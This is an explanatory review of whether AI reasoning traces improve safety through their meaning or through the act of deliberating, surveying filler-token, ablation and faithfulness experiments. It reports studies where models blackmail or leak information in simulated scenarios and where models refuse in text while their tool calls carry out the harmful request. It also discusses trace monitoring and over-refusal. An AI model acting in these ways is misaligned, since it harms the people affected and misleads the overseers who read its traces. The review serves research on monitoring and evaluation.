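# Does deliberation make AI models safer through what it says or through the act itself?

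## The question and the terms it needs

Many large language models now write a good deal of text before they answer a question or take an action, such as working notes, a plan, or a check of the request against a set of rules. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) describes a widespread belief that writing it makes models safer because it lets them consider whether a planned answer would violate their safety principles. This belief does not separate the effect of what the text says from the effect of producing it, and comparing a model's behaviour with and without reasoning cannot separate them either.

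A company might connect a language model to its payments system and ask it to clear a backlog of invoices. One invoice requests a transfer to an account that nobody has approved. The model is about to order the transfer, but the company's software requires it to write a short reflection before any payment. The model writes that the account is new, the approval field is empty, and a wrong payment would be hard to reverse. Then, instead of ordering the transfer, it asks a person to look at the invoice.

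The argument in the paragraph may have stopped the payment, as anyone reading the log would conclude. But the paragraph also gave the model about a hundred extra rounds of computation, moved it from issuing commands to writing prose, made it settle a close decision a second time, and put cautious wording right before that decision. Some of this would have happened even if the paragraph had been about an unrelated topic. The same doubt arises with real systems. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* mentions a tool that reminds the company's model, Claude, of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. The company was "still untangling" the effect of the reminder from the effect of the pause.

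### How a model generates text

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, write this as P(wᵢ | w<ᵢ), the probability of token number i given all the tokens before it. The software picks one token using these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. In their example, "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has a probability of 0.33 after the words "So long and thanks for". Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. The software can pick the most probable token every time, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities, in which case the same prompt may produce different texts.

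Each new token adds computation. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers and run all of them for every token they write. A 60-layer model that writes a 100-token paragraph before acting performs 6,000 more layer computations than it would if it acted immediately.

The added tokens also allow a different kind of computation. Within a single pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes it as a token, which becomes input to the next pass. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes the chain of thought as working memory. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve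 only a narrow class of problems if it must answer immediately. If it can first write T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size T (roughly, T elementary logic operations) can solve. A row of dots also gives the model extra passes, but a dot holds no intermediate result for the next pass to use.

The text a model has written becomes part of its input, in one sequence with the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. Markers show who wrote each part, and the probabilities for the next token depend on the whole sequence. So the reflection in the payments case affects the decision much as an extra paragraph in the prompt would, except that the model wrote it.

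### Traces, tool calls, turns and refusals

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its final answer. An ordinary chat model will write one if prompted to, while reasoning models are trained to produce long traces. Korbak and colleagues point out that this training mostly leaves the trace itself unsupervised, because the reward goes to the final answer. The training therefore favours traces that help the model reach a rewarded answer, but does not directly favour traces that accurately describe how the model reached it.

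Ri and colleagues write x for the prompt, r for the trace and a for the final answer. The model first draws a trace with probability P(r | x) and then an answer with probability P(a | x, r), so the overall chance of an answer is an average over all the traces the model might have written:

P(a | x) = Σᵣ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

The whole dispute is about the last factor. It may depend on what r means, or only on whether an r of some length and style is in that position.

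A tool call is a structured request, such as the name of a payment function with an amount and an account number. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains, the model writes the request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" for a language model with a set of such tools and little else, free to respond in prose or with a call. The harmful act in the payments case is therefore a short piece of text in a fixed format, and holding back means the model produced other tokens instead. Some tools have no outside effect, such as the "think" tool Anthropic has offered, which gives Claude a place to write in the middle of a task. This is distinct from the longer reasoning Claude can do before it begins a response.

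A turn is one input to the model and the output it produces in response. Later turns contain the text of earlier ones. In a conversation, the next input usually comes from a person. For an agent, it is often the result of the last tool call, so one task can take dozens of turns with nobody watching.

A refusal is a response that declines the request. Refusals are fairly easy to recognise in plain chat but harder to recognise when a model has tools. *Mind the GAP* (2026) documents models whose text declines a request while their tool call carries it out. Determining whether a reflection step stopped an agent therefore requires checking its tool calls as well as its text.

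### Content effect and process effect

The content effect of an intermediate step is the part of the resulting behaviour change that depends on the meaning of its text. The process effect is the part that remains when the step still happens but an experimenter has removed or replaced that meaning, for instance by substituting dots for the reasoning.

To express the definitions as arithmetic, we measure how often the model takes the harmful action in three conditions: without the step (H₀), with the step as the model wrote it (H₁), and with the emptied step (H₂).

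- Total effect = H₀ − H₁
- Process effect = H₀ − H₂
- Content effect = H₂ − H₁

Suppose the payments agent makes the bad transfer in 60 of 100 trials without reflection and in 20 with it. The total effect is 40 points. If replacing the reflection with an equally long row of dots reduces the number to 50, 10 of those points come from the process and 30 from the content. If the dots reduce it to 25, the split is 35 and 5. A company that ran only the trials with and without reflection would see the same drop from 60 to 20 in both cases.

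Either the content of deliberation or the act of deliberating can make a model less safe. For example, a model may commit a harmful act because deliberation produced a justification it would not otherwise have found. The content then makes the model less safe, even if the pause itself helps.

The split between content and process also depends on the replacement text, because there are several ways to remove a paragraph's meaning. Dots preserve little besides its length. A paragraph about the weather preserves fluent prose. Scrambling the original words keeps the vocabulary of risk and approval but destroys the argument. Each replacement separates content from process slightly differently, so a figure for either effect means little without a description of the replacement used.

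### Four ways a step could act without its meaning

The simplest explanation is that deliberation adds computation. Every token in the deliberation step, even a dot, gives the network another pass before it produces a decision, and those passes might let it detect the empty approval field it would otherwise have missed. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes an earlier proposal of this kind, in which researchers append learnable "pause tokens" to the input to allow additional computation before any output.

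A step can also change the format of the output. A model may have learned to refuse in conversation without learning to refuse in tool calls, and Gupta and colleagues found models that refuse a request in chat but carry out its equivalent through a tool. Reflection has the agent write prose instead of commands, and the agent refuses more readily in prose, whatever the prose is about.

Making a model decide again also draws a fresh sample, which can differ from the first. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) showed that a model can refuse a harmful prompt on one run and answer it on the next. If a model makes the bad transfer in six runs out of ten, and the software stops it just before the transfer and makes it decide again, it will hold back four times in ten even if the reflection has no effect.

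Finally, earlier text influences later text. Much of a model's training consists of predicting the most likely next token from the context, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, expected a history of errors to make further errors more likely. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, use the term "carryover" when a behaviour in one turn tends to recur in later ones. A worried tone or a previous refusal could make the model more likely to refuse next, even when the stated reasons are bad.

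### Why a fall in harmful answers is not enough

Studies of safety usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. The over-refusal rate (ORR) is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, write the ORR as a conditional probability, P(refusal | benign prompt). For harmful prompts, they count only responses with unsafe content, so a harmless answer to such a prompt does not count. A standard kind of over-refusal is refusing a harmless request that contains alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

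The easiest way to lower the ASR is to refuse more requests of every kind, which also raises the ORR. For example, suppose a model complies with 40 of 100 harmful requests and refuses 4 of 100 harmless ones. If an added step turns half of its answers into refusals at random, the ASR falls to 20%, which looks like a considerable gain in safety. But the model also refuses 48 of the 96 harmless requests it used to answer, so the ORR rises to 52%.

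| Invented example | ASR | ORR |
|---|---|---|
| No added step | 40% | 4% |
| Step that refuses half of everything at random | 20% | 52% |
| Step that helps tell harmful from harmless | 20% | 4% |

In general, if a step turns a share c of would-be answers into refusals, whether or not the requests are harmful, the ASR becomes (1 − c) · ASR and the ORR becomes ORR + c · (1 − ORR). At c = 1 the model refuses every request, so its ASR falls to 0 but its ORR rises to 1, which makes it useless.

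Real models are rarely so crude. It is more accurate to picture a model as giving each request a suspicion score and refusing those that score above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off makes the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, which moves it along the trade-off. Better judgement would push the scores of harmful and harmless requests further apart, so that one rate could fall without the other rising. Only a test that includes harmless requests can distinguish better judgement from a lower cut-off.

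Either the process effect or the content effect could improve a model's judgement or simply make it refuse more often. Extra computation might help a model distinguish dangerous requests from those that merely sound dangerous, so that it complies with fewer harmful requests and refuses fewer harmless ones, whatever the text means. The content of a trace full of warnings might lead the model to refuse harmless requests. An experiment therefore has to vary the meaning of the deliberation step and, separately, the harmfulness of the request.

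### What depends on the answer

The distinction matters to the person who signs off on the payments agent because it determines how useful the log is. If the content of the paragraph stopped the transfer, its reasons were part of the cause. It then makes sense to check them, to improve the instructions that prompt them, and to worry about an attacker who hides a persuasive bad argument in an invoice. If any interruption would have stopped the transfer, the reasons in the log explain very little, however sensible they sound, and a monitor that reads traces for signs of trouble may be checking text that had little effect on the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reflects what produced the answer. Even a large content effect would not establish it, since a paragraph can push a model towards refusing and still leave out other influences on the decision. A process effect would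 still prevent bad payments, but the company would not know what was preventing them. An update that shortened the traces to save money could remove the protection even if every rule in the model's instructions stayed the same.

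## Experiments that separate the act from the content

The company with the payments agent could find out what protects it by running the same invoices many times with the same model, instructions and sampling settings, changing only the reflection. It would count the bad transfers in each version of the experiment, which researchers call an arm. It is hard to choose what to replace the reflection with, because every replacement changes something besides the argument.

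Several of the designs go back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The researchers sampled 100 reasoning traces from a 175-billion-parameter chat model for each question in eight multiple-choice tests. They then cut, corrupted, reworded or blanked out the traces to see whether the answers changed. None of the tests measured refusals or harmful actions, so the study's methods are more relevant to safety than its results.

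### What each control holds fixed

Removing the reasoning altogether measures only its total effect, and it is hard to do because a model can reason elsewhere in its output. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three models answer hard problems from altered copies of their own traces. With no trace at all, DeepSeek-V3.1 still solved 46% of the problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, because it could reason inside its answer. When the researchers made it continue directly from the words "Thus, the answer is", it solved none. An agent told not to reflect could similarly reason in the message accompanying a tool call, so the experimenter has to force an immediate action or check that nothing came before it.

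Replacing a model's reasoning with filler tokens keeps the extra passes through the network but removes the words. Lanham and colleagues replaced each reasoning trace with a row of ellipses, varying the length from zero up to that of the longest trace collected for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and on two of the tests it fell slightly, possibly because such sequences were rare in the model's training data. So when dots fail to help, either the extra passes are useless for that task or the dots disrupted the model enough to hide the benefit of the passes. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 17 kinds of filler and found that some shift the model into a different mode of behaviour.

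A length-matched control replaces the reflection with a paragraph on an unrelated subject, such as the weather, that has the same number of tokens and keeps the grammar and prose format. This is the closest thing to a placebo. If it lowers the rate of bad transfers, some mixture of extra computation, changed format, a fresh sample and the presence of earlier text is responsible, but this control cannot separate their effects. No text is completely inert, either. A digression can distract the model from the request, and even a paragraph on filing procedures may lead it to consider approvals.

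It therefore helps to know how much a harmless edit changes the output. *Compared to What?* (2026) compares each edited prompt with a paraphrase that keeps the original meaning and changes about as many tokens. It also runs the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary by chance. Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the reasoning traces and found similar accuracy, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning did not depend on its exact phrasing.

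Shuffling a trace keeps its vocabulary and length but should destroy its argument. When Chen and colleagues put the lines of each trace in random order, accuracy on the AIME mathematics problems changed by at most one point in all three models. Even with every word shuffled, two of the three did about as well as before. Blanking out the digits, however, brought accuracy to zero. The useful content was in the numbers, which shuffling leaves intact. Shuffling the words did more damage on programming problems, where one model, OLMo-3.1, went from solving 56% to almost none. A shuffled reflection on the invoice would still contain "unapproved" and "irreversible". If it prevented as many bad transfers as the original, the order of the argument would not matter, but its content still might.

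Giving a model reasoning borrowed from another prompt tests whether it needs reasons that apply to the invoice it is handling. The borrowed text has the length and tone of deliberation but is about a different case. The result depends on the source, because the text conveys general caution if it ended in refusing another payment and permission if it ended in approving one. The text may also name the wrong account or amount, and the model could hesitate simply because the facts do not match. Experimenters who borrow from both harmful and harmless cases can at least see how much the source matters.

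Another experiment replaces the agent's reasoning with reasoning for the opposite conclusion, keeping the topic and the facts the same. If the agent makes more bad transfers after reading a case for paying, then text in that position can steer it. This does not show that the original reasons steered it, since the agent may follow whatever recommendation it read last. Lanham and colleagues ran a similar experiment, in which they put a mistake into one sentence of a trace and had the model generate the rest. In one algebra problem they changed 24% to 20%. The reasoning then reached a wrong result of 6%, and the model chose the option it judged closest. Stating the opposite answer without reasons can have much less effect. Chen and colleagues inserted sentences stating a false answer, three for each time the true answer appeared, and accuracy on mathematics did not change.

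Truncation avoids foreign text altogether, because everything that remains is the model's own writing. Lanham and colleagues cut each trace after every sentence and asked for an answer at that point. On three of the easier science tests the trace changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, while on algebra word problems it did so more than 60% of the time. *LIFT* (2025) expresses the same idea as a fall in log-probability. For a prompt x, an answer a and a trace with steps r₁ to rₙ, the score of step i is

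log P(a | x, r₁ … rₙ) − log P(a | x, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

A high score means that the answer depends on step i and everything after it. But truncation removes both length and meaning, so it cannot show which of the two matters. With refusals, truncation can also show how early a decision forms.

In the remaining control, the agent acts first and writes its full reasoning afterwards. The model generates text in order, so this reasoning cannot influence the action before it. If harmful actions still become less common, the instruction to reason must have changed something before any reasoning took place, perhaps by making the whole prompt sound more careful. The control cannot show what matters about reasoning written before the action. In a long task, it also isolates the instruction's effect only for the first action, because the reasoning then becomes part of the input to the next one.

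### A worked example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical experiment with 200 runs in each arm, an agent takes a harmful action in 30% of runs when it answers directly, 24% after neutral text, 18% after borrowed reasoning and 10% after its own reasoning.

| Invented example | Harmful actions | Gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to neutral text | 30% to 24% | 6 | 4.4 |
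| Neutral text to borrowed reasoning | 24% to 18% | 6 | 4.1 |
| Borrowed reasoning to own reasoning | 18% to 10% | 8 | 3.4 |
| Direct answer to own reasoning | 30% to 10% | 20 | 3.9 |

The natural reading is that having any text of that length adds 6 points, text that sounds like deliberation adds 6 more, and reasoning about the case itself adds 8. The process effect is therefore 6 points and the content effect 14 when the replacement is neutral text, but 12 and 8 when it is borrowed reasoning.

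The standard error measures how much a difference would typically vary across repeats of the experiment. For two independent arms with rates p₁ and p₂ and n runs each, it is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]. For the first step that gives √[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76)/200], or about 4.4 points. A rough 95% interval extends two standard errors either way, from about −3 to 15 points. The data are therefore consistent with a process effect of zero, and the experiment has not established that neutral text does anything. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 24% would require roughly 850 runs per arm. The evidence is much stronger for the 14-point difference between neutral text and the agent's own reasoning, which has a standard error of 3.7 points.

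Even that assumes the runs are independent. Ten repeats of each of 20 invoices give less information than 200 different invoices, because repeats of the same invoice tend to produce similar results. Using the same invoices in every arm and comparing the arms on each invoice can recover some precision.

The three gains add up to 20 points whatever caused them, because each step starts where the previous one ended. Treating them as the separate contributions of three ingredients assumes that each ingredient has the same effect whether or not the others are present. If the experimenter could deliver the agent's own argument without the extra computation or the change of format, harmful actions might fall from 30% to 12%. The argument would then account for 18 points, and the extra computation and change of format would add only 2. But when those two come first, they account for 6 points and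 the argument for 14, and neither order is more correct.

The last step's share of the total change also depends on the scale. The fall from 18% to 10% is 40% of the total change in percentage points, but half of it in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a harmful action. That fall removes nearly half of the remaining harm, whereas the fall from 30% to 24% removes a fifth.

### Three studies with different answers

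Published experiments that replace reasoning with other text have produced conflicting results about how much the content matters. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied persuasion between models. Hunyuan-7B argued for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that Qwen2.5-7B had already answered correctly. Qwen switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time when Hunyuan's message left out its reasoning trace, and 65.8% of the time when the message included it. Replacing the trace with other text of the same length gave a rate of 62.3% for meaningless padding and 61.6% for random tokens, so padding reproduced 16.0 of the 19.5 percentage points that the real reasoning had added.

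Repeating the conclusion over and over gave a rate of 70.9%, higher than real reasoning did. Stating the conclusion once inside a block of padding reached about 73%, so the repetition was hardly needed. Length had an effect even without any meaning, since 20 padding tokens gave 47.0% and 1,000 gave 67.8%. The content also mattered, because substituting a trace that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written on the same question lowered the rate to 32.4%, below the rate with no trace at all. The researchers attribute this drop to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

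Experiments with images gave almost the reverse result. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) tested BAGEL, a model that writes a passage of reasoning before it draws. The prompts described something without naming it, and an automatic judge scored from 0 to 2 how well each picture matched the intended subject. The average score was 0.88 with no passage, 1.27 with the model's own reasoning, and 0.83 with filler of the same length. Filler therefore didn't help BAGEL, and on two other image systems it had no effect or slightly lowered scores. A single sentence from an unrelated language model, naming the subject and a few details, scored 1.24. On prompts where BAGEL had succeeded without help, its own reasoning made no measurable difference.

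*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found a result in between. Its agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The agent runs on Qwen3-8B, whose reasoning can be switched on or off. With reasoning off, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning on, those rates were 23.2% and 57.9%. Much of reasoning's effect was to make the agent quieter.

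Mendi and Bent then altered the traces and counted how many decisions changed. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, and replacing it with neutral filler of matched length changed 40.3%. Almost all the changes were towards speaking, so they concluded that disrupting the format alone pushes the model back towards how it behaves without reasoning. They attributed the 12.6-point difference to content, because keeping the first half of the real trace preserved that many more of the original decisions than filler did. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸), but they call the effect modest.

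The content effect may be larger than that. When Mendi and Bent trained probes on the model's internal activations, the probes could barely predict the decision three quarters of the way through a trace but could predict it almost perfectly at the end. The first half may therefore leave out the reasoning that determines the decision. The definition used so far counts the full difference between the complete trace and neutral text as content, which here would mean up to 40 points. The true figure depends on how much harm the filler itself did, which can't be measured with this design. The estimate also varied across three training runs with the same reward, which gave gaps of +4.6, −7.0 and +11.0 points.

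Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the text had to supply. The image model needed the name of an object missing from its prompt, which filler could not provide. Qwen2.5-7B could already produce the right answer and only had to abandon it, which length and a confident assertion seem to encourage. The conversation agent needed to speak less often, and running in reasoning mode produced much of that change. On this view, filler would help the payments agent little if it had missed the empty approval field, but perhaps a good deal if it had detected the problem and tended to proceed anyway. This is a guess from related cases, since none of the three studies counted harmful actions. *Why2Speak* comes closest because its model reads its own reasoning before deciding whether to act.

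### How the experiments can mislead

Replacing part of a model's reasoning can have little effect because the model would never have written the replacement. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause into the traces of reasoning models in simulated scenarios where the models blackmail someone or leak information. Sentences that the researchers wrote by hand, or took from other models or contexts, changed the rates of blackmail and leaking very little. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced when resampled at that point had much larger effects, in some cases removing the behaviour completely. An experimenter who tested only the handwritten sentences would have concluded that content hardly matters.

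Deleting a sentence has a related weakness, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea did not reappear in the rest of the trace.

In *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, Wang and Reid (2026) took 335 wordier rewrites of reasoning traces and tested whether the model would have accepted each opening token as its own. None passed, even when the same model had done the rewriting under a different prompt. They therefore sampled each model many times on the same question and paired a short trace with a longer one that followed the same plan. Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace made practically no difference to accuracy on a set of mathematics problems. This method compares only text that models write spontaneously, so it cannot include a condition with meaningless text, such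 as a page of dots.

If models almost never act harmfully to begin with, an experiment can't show how much of deliberation's effect comes from the act and how much from the content. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, designed a prompt that makes a model name the people a decision affects, trace the consequences and state what is uncertain before deciding. They compared it with ordinary step-by-step reasoning on four models and two scenarios, blackmail and corporate espionage, with three runs per combination. None of the 48 runs produced a harmful action. Cooper and Velásquez had decided in advance to treat such a result as a failure to measure anything, and they were right to, because with 24 runs per prompt, a true rate of 12% would still produce no harmful actions about one time in twenty.

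Their blackmail runs also show how a longer trace can distort a count of refusals. Under the new prompt, all 12 runs reached the output limit before the model stated a refusal, although its reasoning up to that point rejected the blackmail. Counting only explicit refusals would have made the prompt look harmful. Separate sets of safe and unsafe requests left more room for change, and the refusal rate of one model, GPT-5.4 nano, rose by 17 percentage points on the unsafe requests and 10 points on the safe ones. Cooper and Velásquez ran no length-matched arm on those requests, so the increase could come from the content of the prompt's five sections or from the extra text the model writes in response to them.

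Models also may not reason for as long as the experimenter asks. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) gave models business decisions designed to trigger human biases, capped their reasoning tokens, and recorded how many they used.

| Ceiling (tokens) | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 (thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
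| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

For GPT-5.1, the three nonzero ceilings on reasoning tokens were in effect a single condition. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 had no condition without reasoning, and they often exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling. A graph of behaviour against the requested budget would therefore have been flat for reasons unrelated to whether reasoning helps. Kraishan instead used the recorded token counts and found no reliable fall in bias as reasoning grew longer. A one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, on all five items that tested it. With only five items, the result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057), but it is tentative evidence that a specific step can reduce bias even when longer reasoning does not.

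Length can also sway whoever scores the results. The persuasion study suggests this risk, because a model that finds padded arguments more convincing may also give padded answers better marks. Wang and Reid used two methods to check that a short trace and a long one contained the same reasoning. The method that used relative length as an input gave estimates of the benefit of verbosity three to four times larger than the other. Hiding the reasoning from the judge helps but does not remove every error. Xu and colleagues' judge saw only the picture and a reference explanation. On 40 prompts, it scored pictures made from the benchmark's own description 0.38 points above those made from the model's reasoning. Two people who rated the same comparison found a gap of 0.03, and the researchers dropped their claim that the description was better. A payments experiment can avoid most of these errors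 by using software to count the transfers, without reading the agent's explanation.

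## Extra computation without meaningful text

To test whether computation alone helps, researchers can give a model filler tokens, which add passes through the network but no useful text, and see whether it gets more answers right. This works best on questions with checkable answers, so nearly all the evidence on filler tokens comes from arithmetic and trivia.

### How a dot can hold a result

For each position in the text, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that depend on all the text so far. The activations at a dot therefore vary with the question before it, even though the dot itself is always the same. Later positions can use these activations through attention, the operation that moves information between positions in a transformer. For example, the activations at a dot after a question about Mozart may encode his age at death, and attention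 can carry that information to the position that produces the answer.

Write h(i, ℓ) for the activations at position i after layer ℓ. Then

h(i, ℓ) = F(h(1, ℓ − 1), …, h(i, ℓ − 1))

where F is whatever layer ℓ computes. The list stops at i, so no position can read a later one, and filler can only work on a question that comes before it. Each layer also reads only from the layer below. A 60-layer model therefore gets at most 60 steps in a row before it produces its next token, however many dots stand in front of it. Dots give it room to do more things side by side, but only a written word can take a result back to the first layer.

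### From no gain to some gain

The models tested in 2023 did not benefit from the extra computation that filler text allows. Lanham and colleagues found no improvement from rows of ellipses, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found none for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

With training, some models have benefited from extra tokens that carry no meaning. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks report in *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) that Goyal and colleagues improved results on a range of benchmarks by including special pause tokens from pretraining onwards, but got mixed results when they added the tokens only in fine-tuning. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman taught small transformers to use filler, but only by training them on worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. They also warned that the failure of existing commercial models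 to benefit from filler was weak evidence about larger models.

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 fairly easy competition problems immediately. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 between the problem and the answer raised accuracy from 45% to 51% (p = 4 × 10⁻⁷), with no special training. Dots raised it to 50% and dummy Latin text to 51%. With longer counts, accuracy rose from 49.0% at 30 to 51.5% at 1,000, then fell to 50.2% at 3,000.

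The prompt had included a statement that the filler would give the model extra space to process the problem, and perhaps that statement helped. When Greenblatt checked, accuracy was 45.8% with the statement but no filler, and 51.1% with filler that the prompt described as a distraction.

With up to 12,000 tokens of real reasoning, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the same problems. Reasoning thus raised accuracy by about 45 percentage points, compared with about 6 for filler. The reasoning and filler differed in length, but more filler would probably not close the gap, since 3,000 numbers did no better than 300.

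Counting to 100 made no clear difference to eleven of the 17 models that Greenblatt compared on generated arithmetic problems, and clearly helped five. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, whereas repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) tests models on questions that chain facts together. A two-hop question might ask which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro did much better with filler that counted to 300, rising from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. Greenblatt could not switch off this model's reasoning, so he wrote the start of its answer and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that unreported reasoning inflated the scores. Claude Opus 4, which does not have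 this problem, rose from 17% to 31% on two-hop questions but only from 5% to 7% on three-hop ones. On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

### What the dots contain

Higher accuracy alone does not show that the model computes anything toward the answer while it processes the dots. Brauer and colleagues examined the internal computations of DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large models with public weights, on tasks where they knew which intermediate values a solution needs.

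| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54%, 72% | – |
| Two facts added | Atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Letter in a name | Last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| System of equations | A chain of invented variables | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

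On the one-fact task, DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% with 100 to 500 filler items. Gains generally grew with filler length, levelled off, and shrank when the filler became very long. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled numbers or letters did roughly 10 points worse. Filler before the question gave no benefit, which is consistent with the equation above if the gain comes from work on the question. On two-fact addition, the net gain was small because counting filler corrected wrong answers on 135 of the 1,500 questions but also made many right answers wrong.

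Models can also write the filler themselves. Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, to write only filler, and it did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

To see what the positions held, the researchers used a logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to activations from a middle layer to show which token they would produce. For two-fact addition in DeepSeek V3, the first fact appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing, so the model had retrieved the atomic numbers but failed to add them.

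Intermediate values are easier to read off if one already knows what to look for, so Brauer and colleagues gave another language model a list of the 50 strongest tokens from the filler positions and had it guess the values without seeing the question. The better of two such judges was right in 82% to 94% of cases, counting only questions the tested model had answered correctly. To test whether the judge was guessing from context, they replaced the true values in the two-fact lists with random numbers. Its success rate fell from 82% to 39% for DeepSeek V3 and from 90% to 28% for Kimi K2.

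The order in which values appeared also fits the limit on depth. On the equations with filler, later steps appeared in higher layers, much as they did without filler, but were spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its working, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

#### The transplant test

Information can be present in a network without affecting its output, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether the activations at the dots affect the answer. They ran pairs of prompts, such as one asking for Schubert's age at death plus 93 (124) and another asking for Mozart's age at death plus 93 (128). They copied the stored activations at the dots from the second prompt into the first and changed nothing else. If the model uses an age stored at the dots, its answer to the first prompt should move towards 128, but if the dots act only as a pause, the copy should make no particular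 difference.

Across 500 pairs with 100 dots each, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. On the equations, where the model had to work out the value rather than remember it, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place, and 6.4% of answers switched to it.

They then compared copying all the dots with copying only some of them. In two-fact addition, replacing the whole row of 50 moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Replacing just the 12 positions where they had found the first fact with the logit lens moved it up 65 places, and replacing the other 41 moved it up 12. The stored activations are therefore specific to the question, and the answer depends partly on them. If it depended on them entirely, full swaps would be far more common.

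### Other ways filler can help

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* extended the comparison to 13 models and found less consistent results. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on four-digit multiplication. GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task. For Qwen3-235B, several kinds of filler hurt multiplication when the prompt had no worked examples but helped when it had ten, while others had the opposite effect.

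One test with Qwen3-235B suggests that filler does not always help by giving the model time to work on the question. The researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to any earlier text, so nothing computed there could concern the numbers to be multiplied. The filler still helped in prompts without worked examples. They suggest that it changed how the model distributed its attention or shifted the answer to a different position.

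They also found that after they trained Qwen3-235B to handle two questions in one response, deleting its reasoning about the first question lowered its accuracy on the second from 96.5% to 94.4%. Replacing the deleted text with one random token fully reversed this small drop. A single token adds very little computation, so it probably served as a cue that the first part was over.

Some researchers have tried to get more out of wordless steps by training models to reason in latent tokens. In one such method, COCONUT, the model feeds its last-layer activations back in as the next input without turning them into a word. In principle this removes the limit on depth, since results return to the first layer. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters used these tokens. Swapping the latent tokens between unrelated multiple-choice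 questions changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points, while swapping written reasoning in the same way cut it by between 19 and 50 points.

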